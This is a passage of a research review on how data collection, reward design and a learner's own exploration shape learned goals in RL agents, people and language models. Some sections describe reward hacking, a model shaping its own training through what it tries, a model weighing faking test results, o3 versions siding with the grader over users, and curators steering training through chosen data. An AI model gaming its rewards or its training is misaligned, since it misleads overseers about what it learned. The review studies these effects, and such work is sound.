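Still, the approach has spread. *RLZero* (2024) used the ExORL procedure to gather data for agents that receive their tasks in ordinary language.

### Who controls the result

Li and colleagues present their finding as a challenge to the common view that offline data should be as exploratory as possible, citing Yarats and colleagues as an example. The two papers' experiments don't conflict, however. The collector determines which policies can stay within the data, and the reward determines which of those policies the agent learns.

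Suppose that every policy that stays within a narrow dataset has a true score between 85 and 95. A pessimistic learner trained with the worst possible reward then scores at most 10 points below one trained with the right reward. For the same reason, rewriting the reward can change the learner's behaviour very little, so control lies mostly with whoever collected the data. If a broad dataset allows scores from 0 to 100, the choice of reward can do far more good or harm, and control shifts to whoever sets the reward.

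Whether the choice of data makes a system safer depends on how far the person collecting it can be trusted and on what can be checked. A well-meaning collector can protect the system against a badly written reward, as in the hopper experiments, but one with bad intentions can choose data that defeats a well-written reward. The second problem is harder to notice, because a reward function may fit on one line, as the hopper's does, whereas nobody can read through a million recorded steps to find what was left out.

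A fairly small amount of broad data may be enough to make a learner follow the reward rather than the behavior of the agent that collected the data. Yarats and colleagues mixed exploratory data with data from an agent trained on a single task, keeping the total at a million steps. When they labelled the mixture with rewards for a different task, TD3 did nearly as well with 25% exploratory data as with 100%. An otherwise similar algorithm that pulls the learner toward the recorded actions gained little from the mixture. Adding varied data to a narrow log may therefore do little to reduce the collector's influence unless the company also changes the algorithm.

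## Experiments on goals that the training levels fail to tell apart

Li and colleagues' hopper learned to hop even though its reward penalised hopping. Other agents train on the correct reward and become good at the task, but then competently pursue a different goal in a new environment. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, where the goal that a developer or user states is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one. Goal misgeneralisation comes instead from the situations in which the agent trained.

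### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in video games with randomly generated levels. In CoinRun, an agent starts on the left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

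Other agents failed in similar ways. One had trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Another had trained to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. A third had trained to open chests in levels where keys were scarce. In levels with plenty of keys, it collected them all before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

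The training levels varied widely, but only in layout. This variety taught the agents to get past obstacles, while "reach the coin" and "go right" still earned the same reward, as the delivery robot's three goals did on its first campus. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels greatly improved the results.

### Why rare exceptions may not be enough

Suppose a share *a* of the training levels separates the intended goal from a substitute, and an agent that pursues the substitute loses *g* in each of those levels. It loses nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is

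a × g

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) trains agents in mazes where reaching some cheese is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies that reward by 0.999. A wasted step therefore lowers the score by about 0.001. An agent that ignores the cheese in one maze in a thousand scores about the same on average as one that always gets the cheese but wastes a step each time. Training that gets within 0.001 of the best possible score could end with either agent.

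For returns between 0 and 1, their first theorem shows that if *a* is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, at least one policy is good enough for training yet pursues the substitute everywhere. Suppose 90% of the levels in later use separate the goals, and the substitute loses more than 0.8 in each. The policy then loses more than 0.72 on average, after losing at most 0.001 in training. A test on fresh levels from the training mix would show only the smaller loss.

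The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it.

### Selecting levels by regret

An agent's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the return it gets. An adversary that could choose levels to maximise regret would give a corner-seeking mouse only mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. The mouse's average loss would then be g instead of a × g.

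Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem concerns training that minimises this worst-case regret. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of zero, the policy loses at most ε in any level, and therefore at most ε on any mixture of levels, whatever the share *a*.

To test how close real algorithms come to this, they built three tasks on a 13-by-13 grid.

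| Task | Rewarded goal | Substitute goal | Levels that separate them | Share that plain training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese placed at random | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | About 10% |

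Plain training (domain randomisation) draws new levels from a fixed mix. The researchers varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Below the shares in the last column, the agents did badly in separating levels but still reached the corner or the dish, or stockpiled keys, so they had kept their skills.

Even a large number of levels that separate the goals can be too small a share of training to teach the intended one. Under the study's settings, a run in the corner task covers about 1.6 million mazes, so a 1% share is about 16,000 mazes with the cheese placed at random. Agents trained with that share still learned to go to the corner. In CoinRun, 2% or less was enough, so the threshold depends on the task.

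The researchers compared plain training with two ways of selecting levels by regret. Prioritised level replay tries the agent on new levels, estimates the regret in each, and keeps a list of the 4,096 levels with the highest estimates for training. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the listed levels, such as moving a wall or the mouse's starting point, so one separating level can produce many more. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

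Both methods require the best possible return in a level. One estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved there. The researchers also tried the exact value, which they computed with a path-finding algorithm written for these mazes, though few real tasks would allow such a calculation.

In the corner task, every regret-based method learned the intended goal at a 1% share, where plain training failed. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Prioritised replay with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall. Some trained mice also had blind spots, places where they failed to get the cheese.

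### Where selection failed

In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than plain training. The levels that distinguish the goals contain few chests, so an agent seldom achieves a high return there by luck. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one, and now opens one every time. Ignoring delays, its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0, so ACCEL drops the level from its list. The researchers suspect that ACCEL's extra flexibility then did harm by letting the bad estimates distort the selection of levels further.

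Selecting the levels with the lowest return doesn't work either. In the corner task, for most training mixes, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80% of the mazes selected this way. Every policy gets the lowest possible return in such a maze, so agents learn nothing from it. Its regret is zero, so selecting for high regret would not favor it. Agents trained on the lowest-return levels failed even in ordinary levels.

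Longer training helped a little. In the dish task with a 0.1% share, plain training gradually stopped producing dish-seekers after 200 million steps. At lower shares, plain training did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

Selection also can't find levels that tell the goals apart if there are none to select. ACCEL succeeded even without such levels at the start when the researchers let its edits move the cheese anywhere, but this requires a simulator that can build the new maze and run the agent in it, so a fixed log isn't enough.

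Finally, the reward must be correct in the levels that separate the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but it can be hard to arrange. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns to predict whether computer code is correct. Even if all its training labels are right, it may instead learn to predict what a human engineer would say. Only code that fools the engineer separates the two goals, and the engineer would mislabel that code.

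### When the reward is learned too

The comparisons people make to train a reward model may fit two different rewards equally well, so the agent may never receive the correct one. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion, a form of causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that is only correlated with what matters.

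In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward misidentification with simulated robots. They recorded runs by an expert policy with varying amounts of random action, and a program used the true reward to mark the better run in each of 52,326 pairs. They trained a reward model on these judgments, then used it to train a new agent.

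| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot should reduce the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Most of the recorded runs approached from the front, so the model learned to reward a lower *signed* distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. At 30 cm and 5 cm in front, the correct and learned scores agree, at −30 and −5. At 10 cm behind the mouth, the correct score is −10 and the learned score is +10. The new agent moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the data, and the new agent folded its arm and spun.

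The reward models did score this behaviour higher. The feeding model gave an average score of 277 to the agent trained on it and 124 to the agent trained on the true reward. A level selector that relied on this model would therefore assign higher regret to the robot that fed people properly.

Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles greatly improved reaching but did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the distance itself. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for straying from the recorded runs, which is roughly what pessimistic learners do. Performance got worse because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty as well.

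A program supplied all these judgments, so the results come from the choice of runs, not from human inconsistency. Adding human-like errors to the judgments made the agents perform even worse, including where the reward model's accuracy on new pairs stayed high.

### Which substitute an agent learns

A curator who leaves out the cases that separate the candidate goals must still predict which goal the learner will adopt. That depends partly on how prominent each goal is in the learner's input. In the dish task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position once. When each position was encoded once, even plain training was fairly robust with only a small share of separating levels.

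Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to use agents' training histories to predict how their goals would generalise. The agents searched small mazes for an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Another 96 trained on one object and then a second, with three million steps on each object. Including agents that trained with an irrelevant object in the maze, there were 298 in total.

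The researchers then gave every agent a choice between two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on. They scored every object from each agent's choices, much as chess ratings score players from their games. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs that were not near-ties, although nothing in training had rewarded such consistency.

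Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest effect.

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young simulated training with only ten hidden numbers per agent, although each real network had 4.8 million weights. Eight would have done as well. In a simplified version of their model, each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value *v* is the sum of its two. Training on an object raises *v* to a target T, and each of its features gains

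k × (T − v) / (sum of k over the object's two features)

where k is how readily the network learns that feature. Their fitted results imply a T of about 1.43 and a k of about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. If all values start at zero and the interactions between features are left out, the rule gives:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
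| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

In the second row, the agent already values red when it first meets the red cross. The cross is worth 0.81 before any training on it, so its shape has less value left to gain. In the real agents, too, a feature that both goals shared became stronger, the new feature gained less than it would have otherwise, and features of the first goal kept much of their value. Reversing the order changed the result when the goals shared a feature, but had little effect when they didn't.

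The full model has 57 fitted settings, shared by all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of the pairs that weren't near-ties, or 79.03% when the researchers disregarded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. On the first measure, a version given only the last training stage scored 77.28%, and a version given both stages but not their order scored 87.10%, so most predictions depended on what the agent had trained on and hardly at all on the order. These figures come from the data used to fit the model, but its prediction error was almost the same for agents left out of the fitting. When fitted only to one-goal agents, the model also predicted outcomes for two-goal agents with about half the error of assuming that all outcomes were equally likely.

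A curator could use a model like this to forecast which goal ambiguous data will produce. So far it works for one network design and one algorithm, in mazes. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they could not measure how much the random starting weights matter.

### Whether these agents have values

Brown and Young's agents chose fairly consistently among objects they had never seen, which is some evidence that they have values. But this was only in small mazes with two objects. A network that simply heads for whatever looks most like its old target would also produce consistent scores, without the planning that stricter definitions of a value require.

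The goal one infers for the CoinRun agent depends on which of its two parts one examines. The part that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward suggested different goals, and neither goal was the coin. The estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. An agent guided by those estimates should have stopped at the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent got that far, it kept going right.

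The persistence of early goals is also weaker evidence than it may seem. In the runs that Brown and Young analysed to study it, an agent that had learned to seek blue diamonds then trained in mazes that contained only a red cross. Its attraction to blue diamonds did not reduce its reward there, so the second stage created no pressure to unlearn it.

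## Learners that choose their own experience, human and artificial

Fujimoto and colleagues noted that an agent collecting its own data tends to correct its overestimates. It may never correct an underestimate, though, because it gets no more evidence about something it avoids. A mistaken dislike can therefore last indefinitely, in people as well as programs, even when no one else selects the learner's data.

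### A gamble that everyone abandons

Suppose a learner can take a safe option that always pays 0 or a gamble that pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the two options are equally good on average. The learner starts with the gamble, keeps a running average of its payoffs, and switches permanently to the safe option once that average is negative.

Half of all learners lose the first draw and quit. None quit on the second draw, since a learner that won the first still has an average of at least zero. On the third, those that won once and then lost twice quit. They are an eighth of all learners, which brings the total to 62.5%. After 100 draws 92% have quit, after 1,000 draws 97.5% have, and the share approaches 100% as the draws continue.

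A short equation covers unequal odds too. Let p be the chance of winning a draw and h the chance that the learner ever quits. The learner quits if it loses the first draw, or if it wins and its total later drops by one point and then by another. Each of those drops has the same chance h, so

h = (1 − p) + p · h²

The solutions are 1 and (1 − p)/p, and the smaller one applies. With p = 0.5, both are 1. With p = 0.6, the gamble is worth 0.2 more per draw than the safe option, yet h is 0.4/0.6, so two-thirds of learners abandon the better option for good. With p = 0.4, all learners rightly quit, after five draws on average. A learner that wrongly likes the gamble therefore loses one point in total, while one that wrongly dislikes it misses out on 0.2 points for every later draw it might have taken.

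The rule these learners follow doesn't refer to risk, but someone watching them would probably say that they dislike it, because the safe option never has an unlucky draw that could drive a learner away. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either. They showed that learning from its own choices can bias a learner against risky and unfamiliar options, even if it started with no such bias.

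### Learning which beans to eat

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, looked for the same asymmetry in people. They needed objects nobody had an opinion about, so they invented a computer game called BeanFest, in which students tried to survive on a planet of beans. The beans varied in shape, from round to oblong, and in their number of speckles. Eating one added or removed 10 units of energy. Each turn also used one unit, and students earned five cents for every unit left at the end. The students saw 36 beans three times each and learned a bean's effect only by eating it. The researchers chose which beans were good and bad so that no simple rule, such as "avoid speckles", would work.

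Afterwards, 88 students sorted beans into good and bad without feedback. They correctly identified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. During the game they had learned to avoid bad beans, but they ate the good ones no more often at the end than at the start.

One possible explanation is that losses hold people's attention better than gains do. Three further experiments, which used points instead of energy, tested this against the sampling explanation.

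| Students | What the researchers varied | Effect on the gap between good and bad beans |
|---|---|---|
| 208 | Showing a bean's value only after a student accepted it, or every time | The gap disappeared when students always saw the value |
| The same 208 | Describing the goal as gaining points or as not losing them | None |
| 130 | Encouraging boldness or caution, through the game's description and short maze puzzles | Bold students accepted 69% of beans and cautious ones 56%; the bold had a smaller gap |
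| 137 | Making good beans worth +10 and bad ones −2, or +2 and −10 | Students accepted 73% of beans in the first version and 63% in the second; the first had a smaller gap |

The first row is the most informative. If people attended more to losses, they should have learned the bad beans better even when they saw every value, but they didn't. The bold and cautious conditions also provide evidence against that explanation, although a gap between learning of good and bad beans remained in both.

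Sampling doesn't explain everything the students did, however. Even students who had seen every value tended to judge new beans as bad. In the 208-student experiment, students called about 56% of the new beans bad, although the neutral share would have been half. Apparently a new bean needed less resemblance to a known bad bean to count as bad than to a known good one to count as good. Fazio, Pietri and colleagues (2015), in *Positive versus Negative Valence*, later treated both asymmetries as lasting differences between individuals.

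### One piece of bad advice

The last BeanFest experiment comes closest to the case of a curator. Before the game, the researchers gave each of 75 students a handwritten note, supposedly from an earlier player who had done well. The note advised either eating or avoiding round beans with few speckles. A second note, supposedly from a player who had followed the advice, confirmed it. The advice was true for some students and false for others.

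Students who were wrongly told that bad beans were good ate them, lost energy, and by the fourth encounter avoided them as reliably as students who had been correctly warned. Most students who were wrongly told that good beans were bad never learned otherwise, though they encountered such beans 15 times. At the end they did far worse on these beans than the other groups, which all did very well.

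Among students for whom the beans were good, how often they ate them correlated at 0.89 with their final accuracy. The advice still correlated with accuracy after the researchers controlled for how often students ate the beans, so some students seem to have repeated the note's advice regardless of what they had eaten. Advice also has to be convincing, since an earlier version of the experiment with a milder note and no confirmation had no overall effect. Only about half the students acted on that note, which is why the overall effect was absent, but those who did showed the same asymmetry.

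A false warning is a very easy way for a curator to limit what a student experiences. The curator does not need to hide data or control the game, because a student who believes the warning avoids the beans and so never sees the evidence against it. But the warning changed a belief about payoffs. The students wanted energy throughout, and those who tried the beans generally changed their minds. The students' dislike of the beans resembles the mistaken value estimates of passive agents more than it resembles a new value.

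People can also fall into such a trap by attending to too few features. Suppose mushrooms are poisonous only if they are both red and spotted. A forager who gets ill from one and concludes "avoid red" will never eat a plain red mushroom, so more foraging will not teach them that the spots matter. In *The Limits of Learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) found that people robustly fall into this trap, and that several changes to the task that should have helped did not get them out of it.

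The effect doesn't depend on human psychology. In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues reproduced it with a small neural network that learned to tell good inputs from bad ones. When the network updated its weights only after approaching an input, it kept treating some good inputs as bad.

### What a language model gets to try

In on-policy training, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the update makes the better ones more probable. The model never has to "quit" a response as the gambler does, but it learns little about responses it seldom writes. A softmax policy, which turns a number θ for each response into a probability, shows how little:

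π(y) = exp(θ_y) / Σ exp(θ_z)

The sum runs over all possible responses z. If r(y) is the reward for response y and J is the average reward under the policy, then differentiating J gives

∂J/∂θ_y = π(y) · (r(y) − J)

The bracket is the response's advantage, meaning how far it beats the average. The expected push on a response is thus its probability times its advantage. Take three responses with invented numbers:

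| Response | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.6 | −0.0103 | −0.00927 |
| B | 0.099 | 0.7 | 0.0897 | 0.00888 |
| C | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.3897 | 0.00039 |

C is the best response by a wide margin, but B gets 23 times the push. If B reaches 60% while C is still at 0.1%, C's probability falls for a time, even though its θ is rising, because B's θ rises so much faster. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, lists such rich-get-richer dynamics among the ways a model's starting point shapes the outcome of reinforcement learning.

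These are averages, but a real run draws a finite number of samples. If a response has a probability of one in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100,000 samples is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 9.5%. In the other 90.5% of runs, the grader never scores it, so its reward can't affect training, whether it is the best possible answer or a disastrous one. If its starting probability were one in a thousand, the same run would include it about 100 times.

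*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this point to the motives behind a model's responses. It uses "motives" to mean internal features that persist across tasks, and makes no claim about feelings. A reward can favour a helpful motive over a merely compliant one only if the model sometimes produces both and they earn different scores. A model could in principle influence its own training through what it tries, and Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) examine this possibility in *Exploration Hacking*.

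### Where the starting probabilities come from

A language model's first responses in reinforcement learning depend on the text it has already learned from. Whoever chose that text therefore still has some influence over this stage, even though the model seems to generate all its own data.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, work out how much probability a base model must already give to good responses. They start from Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and a grader picks the best. Let π be a policy that does the task well and π̂ the base model. Their coverage profile is

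Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = Pr[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

where x is a random prompt and y is a response that the good policy writes to it. It measures how often a good response is at least N times rarer under the base model than under the good policy. The coverage coefficient takes the single worst ratio, while this takes the share of cases in which the ratio is too large for N tries to make up.

Suppose the good policy always gives the one right answer, while the base model gives it a tenth of the time on 70% of prompts and once in 10,000 tries on the other 30%. The ratios of the good policy's probability to the base model's are 10 and 10,000, so Cov₁₀₀ is 0.3. With 100 tries per prompt, the base model almost always solves the first group but solves only about 1% of the second. It falls about 30 percentage points short of the good policy, and Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that this shortfall matches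 the coverage profile in general, up to constant factors. The theory is less settled for reinforcement learning itself, where they report only that some form of coverage is thought necessary for methods such as GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

The paper's main result should encourage developers. It is a proof that pretraining a model to predict the next word tends to give good coverage of the training data, and that coverage can improve faster than the average prediction loss, without getting worse as responses get longer. That loss is the usual measure of pretraining's success, but it can be a poor guide to later training. In a graph-reasoning task, the model's fit to the data kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse. Pretraining is also unlikely to give good coverage of a task that the training text doesn't cover.

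The same theory shows that removing a behaviour entirely can barely change some measures of coverage. Suppose a source of text contains some behaviour in one response per thousand, and a curator deletes every instance. A model that fits the remaining text perfectly gives the behaviour zero probability. The coverage coefficient is then infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.001 for any N above 1, since 99.9% of the source's responses are as well covered as before. The average performance of best-of-N would hardly drop, but reinforcement learning starting from this model could not reinforce the behaviour, because the model would never produce it.

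Real networks rarely assign exactly zero probability, and they can recombine what they have learned, so deletion is usually less complete than this. An auditor can also compute the probability a model gives to any particular text without waiting for the model to write it, though most behaviours can be worded in a great many ways.

Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can move a model beyond its starting point. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed models' internal features only slightly and gradually, and that it mostly changed formatting features in the late layers. Directly adjusting those features recovered around 80% of the gain from training, which suggests that the training mainly drew out what the model already had. The paper also cites other work that found prolonged reinforcement learning extends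 what a model can solve. The two findings are compatible if long training works in steps, with each newly probable response earning some reward and making others likely enough to try, like the stages of the combination lock.

### Traits that spread without being rewarded

The softmax formula gives every response its own θ, but a network's responses share weights and traits. Training that favours a correct answer therefore also favours its tone, length and any opinions it expresses.

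Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait's average changes under selection. If training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor w before rescaling, and z is 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the rest, the trait's share changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where bars mark averages. Imagine 100 equally likely responses, 20 of which flatter the user. Of the flattering ones 16 are correct, and of the other 80 only 32 are. If an update doubles the weight of correct responses, the flattering ones go from 20 to 36 and the rest from 80 to 112. Flattery's share rises from 20% to 24.3%, though no grader looked for it. In language models that Soubki and colleagues trained with GRPO, estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked how traits rose and fell.

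A curator could exploit this covariance by choosing prompts on which a desired trait happens to accompany correct answers. There would be nothing wrong with the reward function or with any single prompt. Detecting the connection would require a sample of the model's own responses, labelled for the right trait. The covariance also depends on what the model already writes, so the same prompts could favour flattery in one model and brevity in another.

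Chance can also determine some of what a learner experiences. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small chat model 60 times from the same starting point, with the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. Half the runs used a different wording to ask for the reward. The resulting models were quite different. One claimed humanlike feelings, another professed love for the universe, and another had learned to praise its own drafts as deserving full marks. The prompts alone did not determine the result. Zhong describes the work as a toy project, and because the model set its own rewards, the experiment can't separate the effect of the answers it tried from the effect of the scores it gave them.

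### What varied training favours

Training on varied levels helped simulated agents learn the intended goal, because narrow substitutes such as "go to the corner" failed in some levels. In language models, varied training may also favour a substitute goal that works in every training situation.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

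To see why, suppose as a simplification that a strategy's weight doubles with every 1,000 samples in which it earns reward, and that the budget is 10,000 samples. In a single environment, a general strategy and a trick that works only there both double ten times. If the general strategy started with a hundredth of the trick's weight, it still has a hundredth at the end. If the same budget is instead split evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick doubles once while the general strategy still doubles ten times. The general strategy then ends with about five times the weight of any one trick.

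*Physics of RL*, a post with a toy model of the same effect, finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even from a very low starting probability. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes. A comment on the post adds that learning a strategy in one environment must make it more likely in the others, a condition the arithmetic above also depends on. If it doesn't, the general strategy gets one doubling per environment, like every other strategy.

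*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it scores highly through actions its designers didn't intend, and seeks reward when it reasons about what would score highly and acts on that. Meinke gives the example of a model that considers faking the results of a software test, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and writes honest code instead. In training, its actions look the same as those of a model that never thought of cheating. The two could be told apart only in a case where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

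The evidence that real training has this effect is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of the o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run and taught them that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, which would be consistent with the toy model, or the effect may be specific to o3.

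## Surveys of human preferences and the responses people are offered

A grader, human or not, can score only the responses that a model writes. People's choices show what they care about only where the candidate responses differ. Whoever supplies the candidates therefore has some control over which preferences people can express, even when they choose freely and honestly.

### The Bradley-Terry model and a missing feature

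The standard formula for a judge's choice, in which only the difference between two hidden scores matters, is the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two features, a response's clarity and its religious tone:

r = w_c · clarity + w_t · tone

The chance that a judge prefers y₁ is then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(w_c · Δclarity + w_t · Δtone)

where Δ is the feature's value in y₁ minus its value in y₂.

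Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a chatbot user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose that every candidate reply is secular, that one reply in each pair is clearer by one point, and that judges choose the clearer one 73% of the time. The best fit is then w_c = 1. Since Δtone is always zero, w_t can be anything:

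| w_t | Predicted choice of the clearer reply, in the data | Predicted choice of a religious reply over an equally clear secular one |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0 | 73% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |

More judgments of the same kind would not help estimate w_t. For each comparison that y₁ wins, training changes w_t in proportion to (1 − P) · Δtone. Because Δtone is zero, w_t keeps its starting value. If the training method also shrinks unused weights, w_t decays to zero, and the reward model represents people as indifferent to religion.

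An indifferent reward model does not make the language model neutral. Most preference optimization aims at the policy

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the starting model and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from it. If a religious reply and a secular one get the same score, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was. A model that wrote secular replies 19 times as often as religious ones will go on doing so. DPO builds on the same equation, so this holds for DPO too. In a real network the features share weights, and training on clarity could shift the tone as a side effect, but the judges' views on religion would have no part in that shift.

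A weight of zero can also mean that people disagree. If 100 judges compare religious replies with equally clear secular ones and split evenly, the fitted w_t is again zero, with a standard error of 0.2. Without such comparisons, the standard error is infinite. A developer who looks only at the weight can't tell the two cases apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites a result that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the mix of different kinds of judges behind them. It adds that real preferences also break the model's assumption of consistency, since people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

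### What 15,000 people chose

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wanted to know whether the responses that models normally produce differ enough to reveal what people prefer. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or for help talking to one's mother. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and chose a favourite from four responses to each.

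Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model wrote all four responses to each prompt. One was its default answer. For the other three, the researchers asked the model for answers with different perspectives on some value dimension, then picked one for each end of the dimension and a balanced one. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of two that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (such as religion, family and deference to authority) to secular-rational values (which stress reason and individual choice). The second runs from survival values (which put economic and physical security first) to self-expression values (such as autonomy and tolerance of diversity).

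A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. The researchers averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In every country the averages centred near "balanced", with many people toward each of the four corners. The five countries had similar results, although the same two dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect the results were similar because their prompts were everyday and non-political.

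Participants chose the default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, and the main analysis excludes these cases. The default usually expressed self-expression values, so participants often had two such answers to choose from. Including these cases shifts scores toward self-expression but leaves them balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

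Leaving out the default choices makes each person's score noisy. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, so an American who took the default 61% of the time has five or six scored choices left, or about three per dimension. With so few choices, someone who picked at random among the three other answers would often score far from the centre, so part of the spread between individuals is probably chance. People may also have chosen an answer for its style or usefulness. Still, the survey shows that people often pick traditional and survival answers when they are offered them.

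### What 21 models wrote

The researchers gave the same prompts 20 times each to 21 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. A GPT-4o judge compared each answer with the balanced one participants had seen and decided which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. On the survey's own labelled responses, the judge was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on language and dimension.

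In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the corner for secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues call this an algorithmic monoculture. This tendency was somewhat weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

They report that the models' English responses match only 41% of human preferences. To get this figure, they took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure is therefore a share of people, not of choices, and chance could produce a similar one. If the lowest model scores were at the midpoint and everyone made three random choices per dimension, about 40% of people would be counted. The difference between the averages is stronger evidence, because people's scores centred on "balanced" and the models' did not.

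The contents of each set of candidate responses matter most for preference data. Developers usually draw candidates independently from a model at a fixed temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. When the researchers drew four answers this way, the set contained at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30%, averaged across models. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because a model can vary its wording a lot without varying the values it expresses.

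If traditional answers were equally likely on every prompt, a rate of 15% per set would mean about 4% of individual answers were traditional. It would then take 23 independently sampled answers per prompt, more than most judges would read, to include a traditional one 60% of the time.

### Asking for different answers

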